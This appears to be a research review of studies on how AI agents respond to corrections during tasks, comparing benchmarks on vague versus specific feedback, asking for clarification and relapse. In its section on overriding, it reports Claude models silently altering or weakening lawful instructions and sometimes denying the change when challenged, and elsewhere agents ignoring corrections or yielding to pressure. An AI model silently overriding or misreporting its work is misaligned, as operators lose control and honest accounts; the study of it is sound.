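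5. **If the log is unclear, ask the agent to quote your last correction word for word.** Don't repeat the correction in the question, because the agent could copy it from there. An accurate quotation shows that the text is in the context window now, though not that it was there when the agent made an earlier edit. The question is also a new message that may change what the agent does next, so leave it out of any run meant to measure uptake.

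## Whether the agent's next actions change

An agent can read a correction and carry on as before. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) tests how often this happens by sending messages to web agents mid-task and comparing the results with runs that received no message. Its benchmark, InterruptBench, comes close to directly measuring whether agents act on a correction, although its messages are far more specific than "keep it lean".

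### How InterruptBench works

The benchmark has 165 tasks on working copies of a forum, a code-hosting service, an online shop, a shop's administration pages and a map. The agent clicks, types and moves between pages, and a program checks the result.

For each task, a language model rewrote the original request to introduce a flaw, then wrote a short message to fix it. In an addition, the rewritten request leaves out a detail and the message supplies it. In a revision, the rewritten request contains a mistake, such as the wrong date, and the message corrects it. In a retraction, the rewritten request contains an extra requirement and the message withdraws it. Zou and colleagues reviewed the messages by hand to make sure the agent needed them.

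They first ran each agent on the rewritten request alone and counted its actions. Then they replayed the run, inserted the message 60% of the way through and let the agent continue. If the first run took 20 actions, the message arrived after the twelfth. They scored both runs against the corrected request, so the first runs show how often an agent gets the right result without the correction.

### What the messages changed

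The study covered six models from 2025: three Claude models and three open-weight models, which anyone can download. For Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of them, the results for added requirements were:

| | Succeeded with the message | Failed with the message |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without the message | 21 | 1 |
| Failed without the message | 70 | 73 |

Opus succeeded on 22 tasks without the message and on 91 with it. The message turned 70 failures into successes and one success into a failure, a net gain of 69 tasks, or 42 percentage points.

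The same sums for every model and type of message give the number of tasks solved without the message and with it:

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 → 91 | 4 → 89 | 50 → 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 → 73 | 7 → 68 | 43 → 64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 → 63 | 8 → 61 | 29 → 62 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 19 → 49 | 3 → 43 | 27 → 49 |
| Qwen3 | 14 → 44 | 1 → 43 | 33 → 47 |
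| Mistral Large 3 | 14 → 36 | 4 → 29 | 21 → 32 |

Revisions give the clearest evidence that messages change what agents do. An agent that keeps working with the wrong date will rarely get the right answer by luck, so nearly all of Opus's 89 successes must have depended on the message.

Retractions made less difference because agents often succeeded without them. Leaving an extra requirement in place does no harm if the right answer happens to meet it or the agent forgets to apply it. Opus solved 50 tasks without the retraction, so many of these messages were less necessary than the researchers intended. Retractions also turned more successes into failures than other messages did, between five and ten per model. Mistral failed 10 of the 21 tasks it had solved without the retraction. But agents vary from run to run, and some of those tasks might have failed on a second attempt even without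 the retraction.

The 91 successes are 55% of tasks, but that isn't the rate at which Opus follows corrections. Zou and colleagues had no comparison runs in which the agent received the complete request at the start, so some of the 73 tasks that failed both ways may have been too hard for it.

### How quickly agents adapted

The study measures speed with a success curve, SR(k), which is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions of receiving the message:

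SR(k) = (1/N) × Σ 1[τᵢ ≤ k]

N is the number of tasks and τᵢ is the number of actions between the message and success on task i. The bracket is 1 if the agent succeeded within k actions and 0 otherwise. If an agent attempts ten tasks and completes three, after 4, 7 and 15 actions, SR(5) is 10%, SR(10) is 20% and SR(20) is 30%.

For all three types of message, the share of agents that had succeeded rose steeply for about ten actions after the message and then flattened. With added requirements, Opus reached about 50% after ten actions and 55% after thirty, and Sonnet went from about 40% to 44%.

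SR(k) records when the agent finished, which may be well after it changed course. The agent could edit the right field immediately and still need eight more clicks to finish. We also can't use ten actions as a guide to how long an operator should wait for a coding agent. The web tasks normally allow up to 30 model calls, and removing a configuration system from a large project could take more than that.

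The messages added few actions. With added requirements, Opus took about one action fewer per task on average and wrote 138 more tokens. Haiku took the same number of actions but wrote 1,699 more tokens (44%). Most of Haiku's extra text came from tasks that it failed both with and without the message, where it wrote 2,624 more tokens on average. In the 52 tasks that it passed only with the message, it took 2.3 fewer actions and wrote only 331 more tokens. (The paper's discussion gives much higher figures for these 52 tasks, but according to its table those figures belong to the three tasks that Haiku passed only without the message.) So an agent that writes more after a correction isn't necessarily making good use of it.

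Revisions and retractions often saved work. Opus took 4.4 fewer actions on average after a revision and 8.1 fewer after a retraction, probably because without the message it kept looking for something that was wrong or needlessly narrow.

### Several messages and different timing

In another test, Zou and colleagues wrote requests that needed up to three messages to correct, with the three types mixed. Opus succeeded on 5.5% of tasks with no message, 21.2% with one, 36.4% with two and 41.8% with three. Mistral improved much less, from 3.0% to 13.9%.

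This doesn't mean that repeating a correction works, because each message supplied another piece of the request. An operator who writes "leaner" three times adds very little after the first. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% between the second message and the third. The researchers suggest that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop was only one task out of 165.

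The researchers also varied the timing, sending the message after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the original run. Opus did worst with the earliest message, at 47%, and reached 55% to 57% with the later ones. The paper concludes that smaller models, by contrast, cope badly with late messages, but this is unreliable because the published results for Haiku and DeepSeek are identical on all five websites at three of the four timings. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so somebody probably copied the rows by mistake.

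### The old starting point in the form

In one of the map tasks, the agent accepts a change but fails to make it. The user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh takes longer, and by how much, but doesn't give a starting point. The agent assumes downtown Pittsburgh, enters it in the "From" field and requests the route. The user then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, elsewhere in the city.

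In the failed run, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves downtown in the form, so the website still shows the old route and the agent reports the times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it changes the field and has the site recalculate both routes before answering.

Lin and colleagues found that old assumptions also persist in code, so an operator should check whether the agent has revised what it had already built. New code that looks lean may still rely on the old configuration system.

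The Randyland message at least makes it obvious what has to change. InterruptBench messages are explicit and supply information the task requires, so the benchmark mostly tests whether agents can use new information. "Too heavy, keep it lean" supplies no missing fact, and the export feature would work without the message.

### When the request changes between turns

Most of the pushback in SWE-chat came after the agent had stopped. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) studied changes at that point. The researchers took existing test problems and invented earlier turns leading up to each one. The user might reveal a detail, revise one or switch to a related task. Because the last turn always arrives at the original problem, the original answer key still works.

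Nine models went through conversations with six such changes, two of each kind. GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school math problems and from 86% to 80% on real software bugs. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, solved none of the software tasks. GPT 5.1 often reached its limit of 100 tool calls per turn, mostly by searching and reading files, so its score of zero is weak evidence of whether it understood the changes.

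The type of change mattered a great deal. After two revisions, GPT 5.5 lost two to four percentage points on the math, database and search problems, and it solved two more of the 50 software tasks than with no changes. After two task switches, its scores fell by 11.5 points on the math problems and 15 on the database problems. A current agent can usually replace one detail with another if the user states both clearly. "Keep it lean" doesn't specify a detail to replace, and if it means a redesign, it may be more like a task switch.

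Tack and colleagues also tried to separate knowing what the user wants from acting on it. After each turn, they asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current request. It was right 96% of the time after two revisions and 82% after two switches.

In a second test, GPT 5.5 received the full current request again at every turn. On database problems with two switches, this raised its accuracy from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole problem at once. Restating the request thus recovered ten of the fifteen lost points. In the other five, the model had the correct request and still wrote the wrong query. This split is rough because the test used only 100 problems, but it suggests that an operator can help by restating the current goal, for example "one export function, CSV only, no settings", which would also make the correction less vague.

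### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Harnesses normally deliver messages between model responses. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) instead stopped models in the middle of their reasoning, inserted an update and let them continue. They used math and programming problems and mainly small open-weight models, since companies with closed models don't let outsiders insert text into the reasoning.

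Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. A common cause was what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model questions whether the update is correct and continues with its original reasoning. In one problem, a jury awarded scores from 0 to y, and the update changed the lowest score to 1. The model reread the problem, noted that the two versions conflicted and began going back and forth over which was right. Self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors after updates that came 30% of the way through, although one of the three main models, GPT-OSS, showed little of it.

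The unusual delivery probably explains some of this. The update appeared inside the model's own reasoning, where a supposed user message is reasonably suspect. When Wu and colleagues added a sentence in the model's voice confirming that the update came from the user, the problem disappeared on the two easier math sets and shrank on the harder problems. Sending the update as a separate user message also worked better than inserting it without explanation. The self-doubt rates therefore shouldn't be applied to ordinary agents. An operator whose correction contradicts the original request could still say so: "I know I asked for adjustable formats earlier. I've changed my mind."

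The researchers also tried a message much closer to "keep it lean", telling the model to answer faster without saying which steps to skip. Two of the three main models generally wrote less, while the third, Magistral, barely changed. The request did little harm on easy problems, but on competition math and programming problems, the models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. The researchers call this panic and attribute more than 90% of the new errors to it. When the request came near the end of a problem, the model sometimes wrote more than it would have without the interruption.

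This is over-correction in response to a vague request. The size of the effect may be different for a coding agent, which has more chances to recover because it can run its tests after deleting something.

### When the user edits the code instead

Operators can also correct an agent by changing its files. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that users made changes in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions, then tested how coding agents respond to such changes. When an agent reached the relevant code, a simulated user changed about seven lines and sent a message about the change, up to three times in a run. The edits looked plausible but were deliberately wrong, and the researchers verified that the task would fail if the agent left them in place, even if it also made a correct repair.

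The edits lowered the average success rate of nine models by 7.7 percentage points on 200 bug-fixing tasks. GPT 5.5 lost only 1.3 points, while Qwen3-Coder lost 16.5. Tan and colleagues also ran several comparisons to find out what was causing the damage:

| What the user did | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Sent messages without editing the code (four models) | −2.0 to +3.0 points |
| Made wrong edits without a message (same four models) | −9.5 to −1.0 points |
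| Made small helpful edits (seven models) | −0.1 points on average |

The interruptions themselves therefore did little harm. The researchers examined failures on tasks that the agent had solved without the edits. The agent kept the user's faulty code in 63.3% of these failures. Claude Opus 4.8 kept it in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with a faulty fix of its own.

SWE-Touch rewards agents for overruling the user, so a high score is no evidence that an agent takes corrections well. An agent that never overrules a human edit would score badly, but it might be what an operator wants after deleting an unnecessary configuration system. The more useful finding is that agents didn't always reread and test code after it had changed. An operator who deletes the configuration system by hand should check that the agent hasn't rebuilt it, even if they told the agent about the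 deletion. Adding a message to the incorrect edits in SWE-Touch didn't consistently help.

### Missing a correction and overriding it

If the configuration system is still there 20 actions after the remark, the agent may have failed to take in the remark, or it may have understood it and decided to keep the system. Repeating the correction could help if the agent missed it, but an agent that chose to keep the system probably needs a reason, or confirmation that the operator means it.

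*When Context Changes* (2026) tests a very simple form of correction, in which a model reads a text that repeatedly assigns new values to a variable and then has to give the current one. In 331 of 333 failures, the model gave an old value. Newer models did much better. In one of the harder versions, GPT-4o gave old values on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. But these updates explicitly replace one value with another, and a vague correction like "keep it lean" does not.

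The agent's earlier work can also pull it back toward the old plan. Camassa and Shiller (2026) point out in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* that language models learn to follow instructions but are also very good at continuing patterns, and the two can conflict. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has picked up a book and walked to a shelf, although its instructions are to put the book on a nearby desk. Everything it has just done suggests putting the book on the shelf. By action 40, the export agent has a long record of adding settings, so adding another is the obvious continuation.

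Overriding is different, because the agent takes in the instruction but substitutes its own judgment. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave 15 models 145 clear, lawful business requests, such as drafting payment terms or updating an internal API, and counted how often they altered or weakened an instruction without mentioning it. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. These two Claude models are much newer and more capable than those in InterruptBench, so silent overrides are not limited to older models.

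When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides over four turns, the model admitted substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of cases. In 20.0%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats. The instructions came at the start of drafting tasks, so the rates may differ considerably for corrections during a run. A vague correction would also make a silent override much harder to detect, because the override could look like an honest misreading.

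An agent may also keep its first answer when it has good grounds to change it. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) calls this contextual stubbornness and tests it separately from giving in to pressure. Suppose a model knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, but it reads a passage that names Perth and the user insists on Sydney. The model has instructions to go by the passage, so "Perth" counts as a successful update, "Sydney" as giving in to the user and "Canberra" as stubbornness. On questions of this kind, one Qwen3.5 model updated 44.0% of the time and gave in to the user 22.5% of the time. In the remaining cases, it kept its original answer or gave another wrong one.

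The stubborn answer in this example is true, because He and colleagues used passages that contradict the facts. Their test measures whether a model uses the information it receives, and they think a model should resist a user's unsupported insistence. That makes sense for facts such as capital cities. But "too heavy" is also an unsupported assertion, and on a matter of taste the operator's opinion is the relevant evidence. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes judging a change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer is right. By that standard, "too heavy" is good evidence that the operator wants something simpler and poor evidence that the code runs slowly. An agent that has learned to resist all unsupported criticism could wrongly ignore the operator's preference.

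An operator has to look at more than the finished work to tell whether an agent missed a correction or overrode it. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026), which tests agents on goals that users later replace or withdraw, similarly notes that its scores alone don't identify which outdated goal caused a failure, so someone has to inspect the run and the output. The best place to start is the agent's first few responses after the correction. If the agent never mentions the correction and keeps the same plan, it probably missed it. If it gives reasons for keeping the settings, it has overridden the correction, perhaps rightly.

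The operator can also use Tack and colleagues' method and ask the agent to state the current requirements. An agent that still lists adjustable settings has missed or misread the correction. If it lists "no settings" and then adds one, it knows what the operator wants but has failed to act on it. This method works less well for vague corrections, because the agent can answer "a lean export feature" without having decided what that rules out. It is better to ask the agent which parts of the existing work it now plans to remove.

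## What is lost when the correction is vague

InterruptBench shows that agents can use a message that supplies a missing fact. To measure what is lost when a correction is vague, a researcher could send "too heavy, keep it lean" to some copies of a paused agent and "remove the configuration system" to others. No published experiment appears to have done this in a long agent run. The closest experiments vary how detailed the feedback is on short problems, or how detailed the initial request is on long tasks.

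### A sentence, a paragraph or just "wrong"

*When Benchmarks Talk* (Pan, Shar and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models programming problems with most of the details removed. A simulated user, which had the full problem and a solution, commented on each attempt for up to five rounds. Depending on the version of the experiment, it wrote a sentence or a paragraph, or suggested changes to particular lines of code. For comparison, the models also spent five rounds criticizing their own work without a user. The table gives the average share of test cases that the final programs passed on three sets of problems.

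| Problem set | Self-criticism only | Sentence | Paragraph | Code suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 3.4% | 27.1% | 38.1% | 42.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 27.4% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 63.1% |
| ClassEval | 48.3% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 75.9% |

A single sentence of feedback brought between 68% and 88% of the improvement over self-criticism that a paragraph did. These sentences were short but specific. One problem asked how long an airline passenger waits for lunch, and the sample sentence pointed out that the program served the seats in the wrong order. Self-criticism is closer to a vague correction, because the model knows that something may need improving but has to work out what. An operator might therefore gain a lot from adding a few words, such as "too heavy, drop the settings but keep the packages".

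The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o, and the feedback gave them facts they needed to pass the tests. "Lean" is a preference that no test checks, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Weaker models also often rewrote a lot of text without changing what the program did. That side result probably does carry over, so a large edit after a correction is a poor sign that the model understood it.

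*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested an even less detailed correction. Models could retry each question up to ten times. After each wrong answer, the model received either the message "The answer is wrong!" or an explanation of its mistake from another model that had been given the correct answer. Llama 4 Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of a set of competition math problems with explanations, but about 47% with only the message. The set has only 30 problems, so the difference is eight problems.

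On GPQA, a science test, the same model reached 96.5% with explanations and about 86% without them. GPQA is multiple choice with four options, so a model that crossed off each rejected answer would get every question right by the fourth try. On similar tests, the researchers noticed that models often stuck to one or two options no matter how many times they were told "wrong".

Even with detailed feedback, every model stopped improving before it reached the score it would have achieved by using the feedback fully. For two versions of Claude 3.7, another model judged that 63% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the test, came from failing to take in clear and accurate feedback. So an operator who has written a precise correction still needs to check the work.

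### The same refactoring in 1,900 characters or 38

Thillen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *CodeTaste*, bring the comparison closer to an agent's normal work. They collected 100 large refactorings that human developers had made in open-source projects, affecting 92 files on average, and asked agents to reproduce them. One version of the request described the refactoring in detail, in about 1,900 characters. The other named only an area to improve, in about 38. ("Too heavy, keep it lean" has 23.)

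The score measures how closely the agent's result matches what the developer did. It is the share of automatic checks for the old and new code patterns that the result satisfies, or zero if the result breaks the project's tests. An agent that satisfies 60 of 80 checks scores 75% if the tests pass.

GPT-5.2, the best of five models, averaged 69.6% with the detailed request and 7.9% with the short one. Agents given only an area to refactor tended to make small changes, and some focused on whatever stood out, such as a typo in a class name. The low score means that they rarely guessed which change the developer wanted, not that they wrote bad code, since a different but equally good refactoring gets little credit. This matters much more to an operator who writes "keep it lean" with a particular change in mind than to one who would accept any simpler design.

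Planning recovered some of the loss. When GPT-5.2 wrote a plan before editing, its score with the short request rose to 15.1%. When it wrote several plans and a judge that knew the right answer picked the plan closest to it, the score reached 20.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing from the choice of plans. An operator can evidently help by choosing among an agent's proposals, but only if one of them resembles what the operator wants.

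These agents started from scratch, whereas an agent at action 40 can use its own recent work to interpret the remark. The gap could therefore be much smaller for a correction made during a run.

### Taking details out of long tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, removed information from long tasks in a controlled way and measured how much agents recovered by asking. Their method has three steps:

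1. A language model divides the request into pieces of information about the goal, the constraints, the inputs or the background. It rates how much a wrong value would damage the result (criticality) and how easily an agent could work out the right one (guessability), each as 0, 0.5 or 1. A piece's priority is criticality × (1 − guessability). The name of a required output file might score 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, while an input file that the agent could find by listing a folder might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.
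2. The model deletes one or more pieces or replaces them with looser wording.
3. Agents attempt the new version several times. If they always fail, the missing information is critical. If they sometimes succeed, or always do, the researchers label the version accordingly. They discard versions that have simply turned into a different task, such as "find all users" in place of "find all users aged 18 to 34".

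The final benchmark has 285 task versions, each made by deleting information from a task in one of three existing sets. Five models attempted them with and without a tool for asking a simulated user questions, though Claude Opus 4.5 did not attempt the software tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Tasks | Full request | Details missing | Details missing, agent can ask |
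|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (MCP-Atlas) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| Office work (TheAgentCompany) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| Software (SWE-Bench Pro) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The size of the drop is partly due to the researchers deliberately including many versions that agents had failed. The recovery is more informative, and it depended heavily on the model. On the software tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and went from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%.

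Agents in ordinary use would probably ask less, as Claude Code did in SWE-chat. The instructions in this test warned the agents that information might be missing and told them to ask for it. The simulated user also had the exact missing value. An operator who has only a vague sense that something is too heavy doesn't have that value.

#### Vague wording can be worse than none

In a separate test with one model, Gemini 3 Flash, Pu and colleagues compared ways of removing the same information. One office task was to make spreadsheet headers "skyblue (#87CEEB)". Deleting the detail left only an instruction to change the background color, while the generic wording was "an appropriate color" and the vague wording was "a specific shade of blue". Across about 230 versions of each kind, the model solved 29.6% of those with the detail deleted, 27.5% of the generic ones and 19.2% of the vague ones.

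The vague version did worst even though, in this example, it contains more information than the deleted one. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume it knows which file, whereas a gap may alert it that something is missing. If they are right, "keep it lean" has the same weakness, because it sounds like a complete instruction and gives the agent little reason to notice that what to cut is unspecified.

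#### When the agent misreads the answer

Asking doesn't help if the agent misunderstands the reply. Pu and colleagues had a language model look for three kinds of misreading. Suppose the export agent asks what is too heavy and the operator answers "the settings". The agent could get the literal meaning wrong and remove packages. It could apply the answer to the wrong part of the task and delete the whole app's settings. Or it could miss what the answer implies, removing the settings but leaving the code that reads them.

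The judge found at least one such misreading in 8% of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts that included a question and in 30% of GPT-5.2's. In 7% to 15% of these attempts, the agent understood the reply but ignored it, used only part of it or applied it incorrectly. The two categories overlap, because applying an answer to the wrong part of the task fits both.

Poor questions were far more common than misread answers. The judge criticized the wording of the questions in 45% to 97% of attempts, mostly because the agent had packed several questions into one.

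### Ten requests for more refactoring

In the refactoring study by Jiang and colleagues, a simulated developer made ten requests that contained almost no detail, with neither a target nor a reason. The study tested five models on 50 algorithm programs of 13 to 229 lines and 10 highly graded student projects.

Most of the agents' work was unnecessary. The first round improved standard measures of code quality, so the programs were not quite as clean as the researchers intended. After that, quality barely changed while the agents kept editing. By the time it first left an algorithm program unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had changed on average 8 times as many lines as the original contained, and GPT-5.4 had changed 31 times as many. These totals cover all rounds up to that point and count a line again each time the agent changed it. On the much larger student projects, the totals were between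 0.5 and 0.9 times the original size.

An agent could stop making changes and later resume. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 first stopped after about three rounds on average, earlier than any other model. When the requests continued, it started again and changed nearly seven times the original number of lines.

The edits also made the code more elaborate. Agents can split code into new functions or fold small functions back into the code that uses them. On the student projects, GPT-5.5 split code 22.6 times per project and folded it back 0.1 times.

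Jiang and colleagues used a keyword detector to count the agents that called the code finished but edited it in the same turn. The detector found such statements in 430 of the 454 turns without edits. Its reported precision of 0.720 is the share of flagged turns that contained no edits, not the share in which the agent really called the code finished. The detector must therefore have flagged about 597 turns (430 / 0.720), including about 167 with edits. They count those 167 as the detector's errors when calculating precision and as the agents' contradictions when measuring behavior. Some may be neither, since an agent might write "the parser is already well-refactored" and then sensibly tidy the tests.

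In a small follow-up test, the agents edited more when the developer gave concrete refactoring directions than when the developer was vague. Specific requests therefore don't necessarily reduce the amount of change, although the developer has at least asked for those edits.

Jiang and colleagues connect their results to older research in which chatbots often gave up correct answers after pushback as slight as "Are you sure?" Newer models vary. The Gemini models in Bui's tests still sometimes gave in to mistaken criticism, while the recent Claude models in AlShikh's often overrode clear instructions. In the refactoring study, agents explicitly declined in 378 of the 454 turns without edits, and in 275 they asked for a concrete goal. That is a good response to an empty request, but agents usually gave it only after several rounds of needless editing.

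### Plans, guidance and test results

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared some of the ways an operator can be specific, using 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 16 hours on average. In one condition, the agent received a plan before it started. In another, it could ask a person for guidance up to three times, and the person explained the next steps without writing code. In a third, it received the test results after each attempt and tried again.

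| Help | Codex, tasks solved | Codex, minutes | Claude Code, tasks solved | Claude Code, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 |
| Test results | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 |
| Plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 |
| Guidance on request | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 |
| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 |

Every kind of help at least doubled the success rate. The differences between the kinds are too small to rank them, because with 20 tasks run three times each, a single run changes the rate by 1.7 percentage points. The difference in time is clearer. A plan achieved about as much as repeated test results in well under half the time, probably because the agent didn't have to try a wrong approach first.

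All of this help gave the agent information it could act on. "Keep it lean" contains no plan or test result, and an agent can't easily check whether its work is lean unless the operator supplies a measure, such as "under 100 lines". The agents were from early 2026, and current ones may need less help with these tasks.

### When a message makes things worse

A correction can also spoil a run that would have gone well. In *RealCLI*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 101 command-line tasks in two ways. The agent either had the complete request from the start or got it gradually from a scripted user, who also changed requirements and sometimes set traps, such as asking for something unsafe.

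Across 11 models in Claude Code, the average success rate was almost the same without a user (47.4%) and with one (46.8%). But with a user, 17.9% of runs went from failure to success and 18.5% went from success to failure. Some of this is ordinary variation between runs, but in the failures, agents often treated a new instruction as a replacement for the whole goal when the user meant it as a refinement. An export agent that made this mistake would respond to "keep it lean" by dropping requirements the operator still wanted, such as support for accented characters.

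Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, measured both benefit and harm on a much larger scale. They took 1,864 completed runs by two open-weight models, returned to almost every step and inserted one of four kinds of message. The message might tell the agent to reflect on its goal, criticize its work, give it the next action from a stronger model or warn it about common mistakes. The agent then continued to the end. This produced about 82,000 alternative endings, each with a simple measure of the message's effect:

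effect = score with the message − score of the original run

If a failed run scored 0 and the new ending scores 1, the effect is +1. A run that already had full marks can only keep its score or lose points. Messages at random points lowered the scores of successful runs by up to 0.14 on average for one model and 0.32 for the other. Some of that loss might have occurred without any message, since an agent that succeeds once may fail when it repeats the same steps.

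The researchers then tried to predict when a message would help, using 14 measures of how uncertain the model was at each step. Uncertainty predicted moderately well which runs would fail, but it was a poor guide to when to intervene. Even the best measure ranked the steps in an order only weakly related to the messages' effects. An operator can likewise notice that a run is going badly without knowing when a correction will help.

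Li and colleagues therefore trained a system on the measured effects. At each step, it estimates the effect of a message and sends it only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold so that the system would rarely disturb a successful run. Scores rose by an average of 7.8 points across 12 combinations of task, model and timing, with gains ranging from about one point to 26. Software wrote all the messages, and most were much more specific than a typical operator's remark, so an operator can't use the system to decide when to send "keep it lean".

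### Asking, guessing or trying something small

When the export agent reads "too heavy, keep it lean", it can ask what the operator means, act on the likeliest reading or make a small change that is easy to undo. The best choice depends on how sure the agent is and how much harm a mistake would do. Let p be the chance that its likeliest reading is right, W the loss from acting on a wrong reading and Q the loss from asking. The average loss from guessing is (1 − p) × W, so the agent should ask if that is more than Q.

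Suppose there is a 60% chance that the operator means the configuration system. Redesigning the whole feature around the wrong reading would waste 20 minutes, and asking would take 5 minutes of waiting and attention. Guessing would waste 0.4 × 20 = 8 minutes on average, so the agent should ask. If the operator won't answer for an hour, it should guess.

A small reversible change reduces the time lost when the agent guesses wrong. The agent could remove only the configuration system, save that as a separate commit (a recorded change that the operator can undo with one command) and report, "I took out the settings and kept the three packages. Did you mean the packages?" If undoing a mistake takes 4 minutes, the average time lost falls to 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 minutes, which is less than the time lost by asking first. The change also gives the operator something concrete to react to, but it has to be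 large enough to show how the agent read the remark. Deleting one unused package would be safe, but the operator would learn almost nothing from it.

These numbers are invented, and no study here tests reversible changes directly. The agent also has to estimate p, and the LHAW result on vague wording suggests that it may be too confident. Asking for clarification has better experimental support. Liu and colleagues found that the models that did better with the user's involvement actively asked for clarification, while those that did worse tended to act on partial information. This is only a correlation, since better models may also ask more. But LHAW tested the same models with and without the chance to ask, and most did clearly better when they could.

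Asking helped most when agents needed the missing information. On the tool-use tasks that agents had always failed without it, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 14% to 70%. On those where agents could work out the missing detail, Claude started at 90% and reached 100%, while GPT-5.2 fell from 95% to 85%.

Agents can also adjust how often they ask. When Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was very busy, it asked 124 questions across 300 attempts, compared with 266 when they told it the user was sitting beside it. It kept about two thirds of the improvement with less than half the questions. An operator can likewise tell an agent how available they are by writing "ask me before removing anything, I'm here" or "use your judgment, I'm away until three".

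If the agent asks an open question, such as "What do you mean by heavy?", it may get another vague answer, since several of the people Sharma and colleagues interviewed struggled to say what was wrong. A question that lists options, such as "Should I remove the settings, the packages or both?", is easier to answer, as long as the list includes what the operator has in mind.

Some changes are too risky to make on a guess, even a confident one. If customers have already saved export settings in the app's database, deleting the configuration system could erase those settings, and undoing the commit would restore the code but not the data.

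## Whether a correction lasts through the rest of the task

An agent can follow a correction at first and then stop following it, as when the export agent deletes the configuration system and later builds a new one. This can happen in three ways, and each leaves a different trace in the session log.

| Cause | What happens | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of influence | The remark is still in the context window but no longer affects the agent's choices | The full remark is in the prompt, but the agent hasn't mentioned it for many actions |
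| Compaction | A summary replaces the part of the session that contained the remark | A compaction comes between the remark and the relapse, and the summary omits the remark or weakens it |
| Pull of earlier work | The agent's old plan or leftover code leads it back to the old design | The full remark is in the prompt, and the agent returns to its old plan or copies old code just before the relapse |

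Compaction is the easiest cause to identify. The other two are hard to tell apart because the remark is still in the prompt in both cases. A tester could copy the session just before the relapse, restate the remark in some copies and remove the old plan from others, then see which change prevents the relapse.

### SWE-INTERACT

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents keep track of a user's requests over a long session. The study ran 75 tasks from three existing benchmarks in two forms. In the single-turn form, the agent received the full specification at once. In the multi-turn form, a simulated user opened with a short, vague request and accepted almost any reasonable plan. The simulated user then read the agent's code after each revision and asked for one change at a time until satisfied. The same tests scored both forms.

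| Model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

Each model attempted the single-turn tasks once and the multi-turn tasks twice, with a different model playing the user each time. The 95% confidence interval for Opus's multi-turn result runs from 20% to 34%, so its small lead over GPT 5.5 could be due to chance. Both models clearly did much worse than with the full specification. They also worked longer, with GPT 5.5 taking 425 steps per task instead of 109.

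The long series of small corrections explains only part of the drop. Raghavendra and colleagues also tried a more forthcoming user, who explained the requirements when asked and sent about half as many messages. When the same model played both users, Opus solved 29.3% of tasks with the more forthcoming user and 22.7% with the original one. Both rates are far below 50.7%.

In SWE-INTERACT, only the opening request was vague. The later corrections were precise, such as the exact name of a function, so the study can't show how long an agent would follow a vague correction like "keep it lean".

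#### Forgetting and other causes

To find out what went wrong, the researchers had GPT 5.5 examine 287 failed runs and assign one or more of five labels to each.

| Label | Share of labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technical bug | About a third | A counter for sent data stays at zero |
| Forgotten requirement | About a third | A new feature leaves out a notification that the user asked for earlier |
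| Misinterpretation | About 14% | The agent treats a list of errors as a single error |
| Requirement never stated | About 12% | The tests call a function in a way that the user never mentioned |
| Regression | The remainder | A later revision breaks behavior that the agent had already fixed |

A run can have several labels, so we can't say that agents forgot something in a third of failed runs. The failed runs with unstated requirements are probably the benchmark's fault rather than the agent's. In most runs, Kimi submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could say more, which made unstated requirements more likely.

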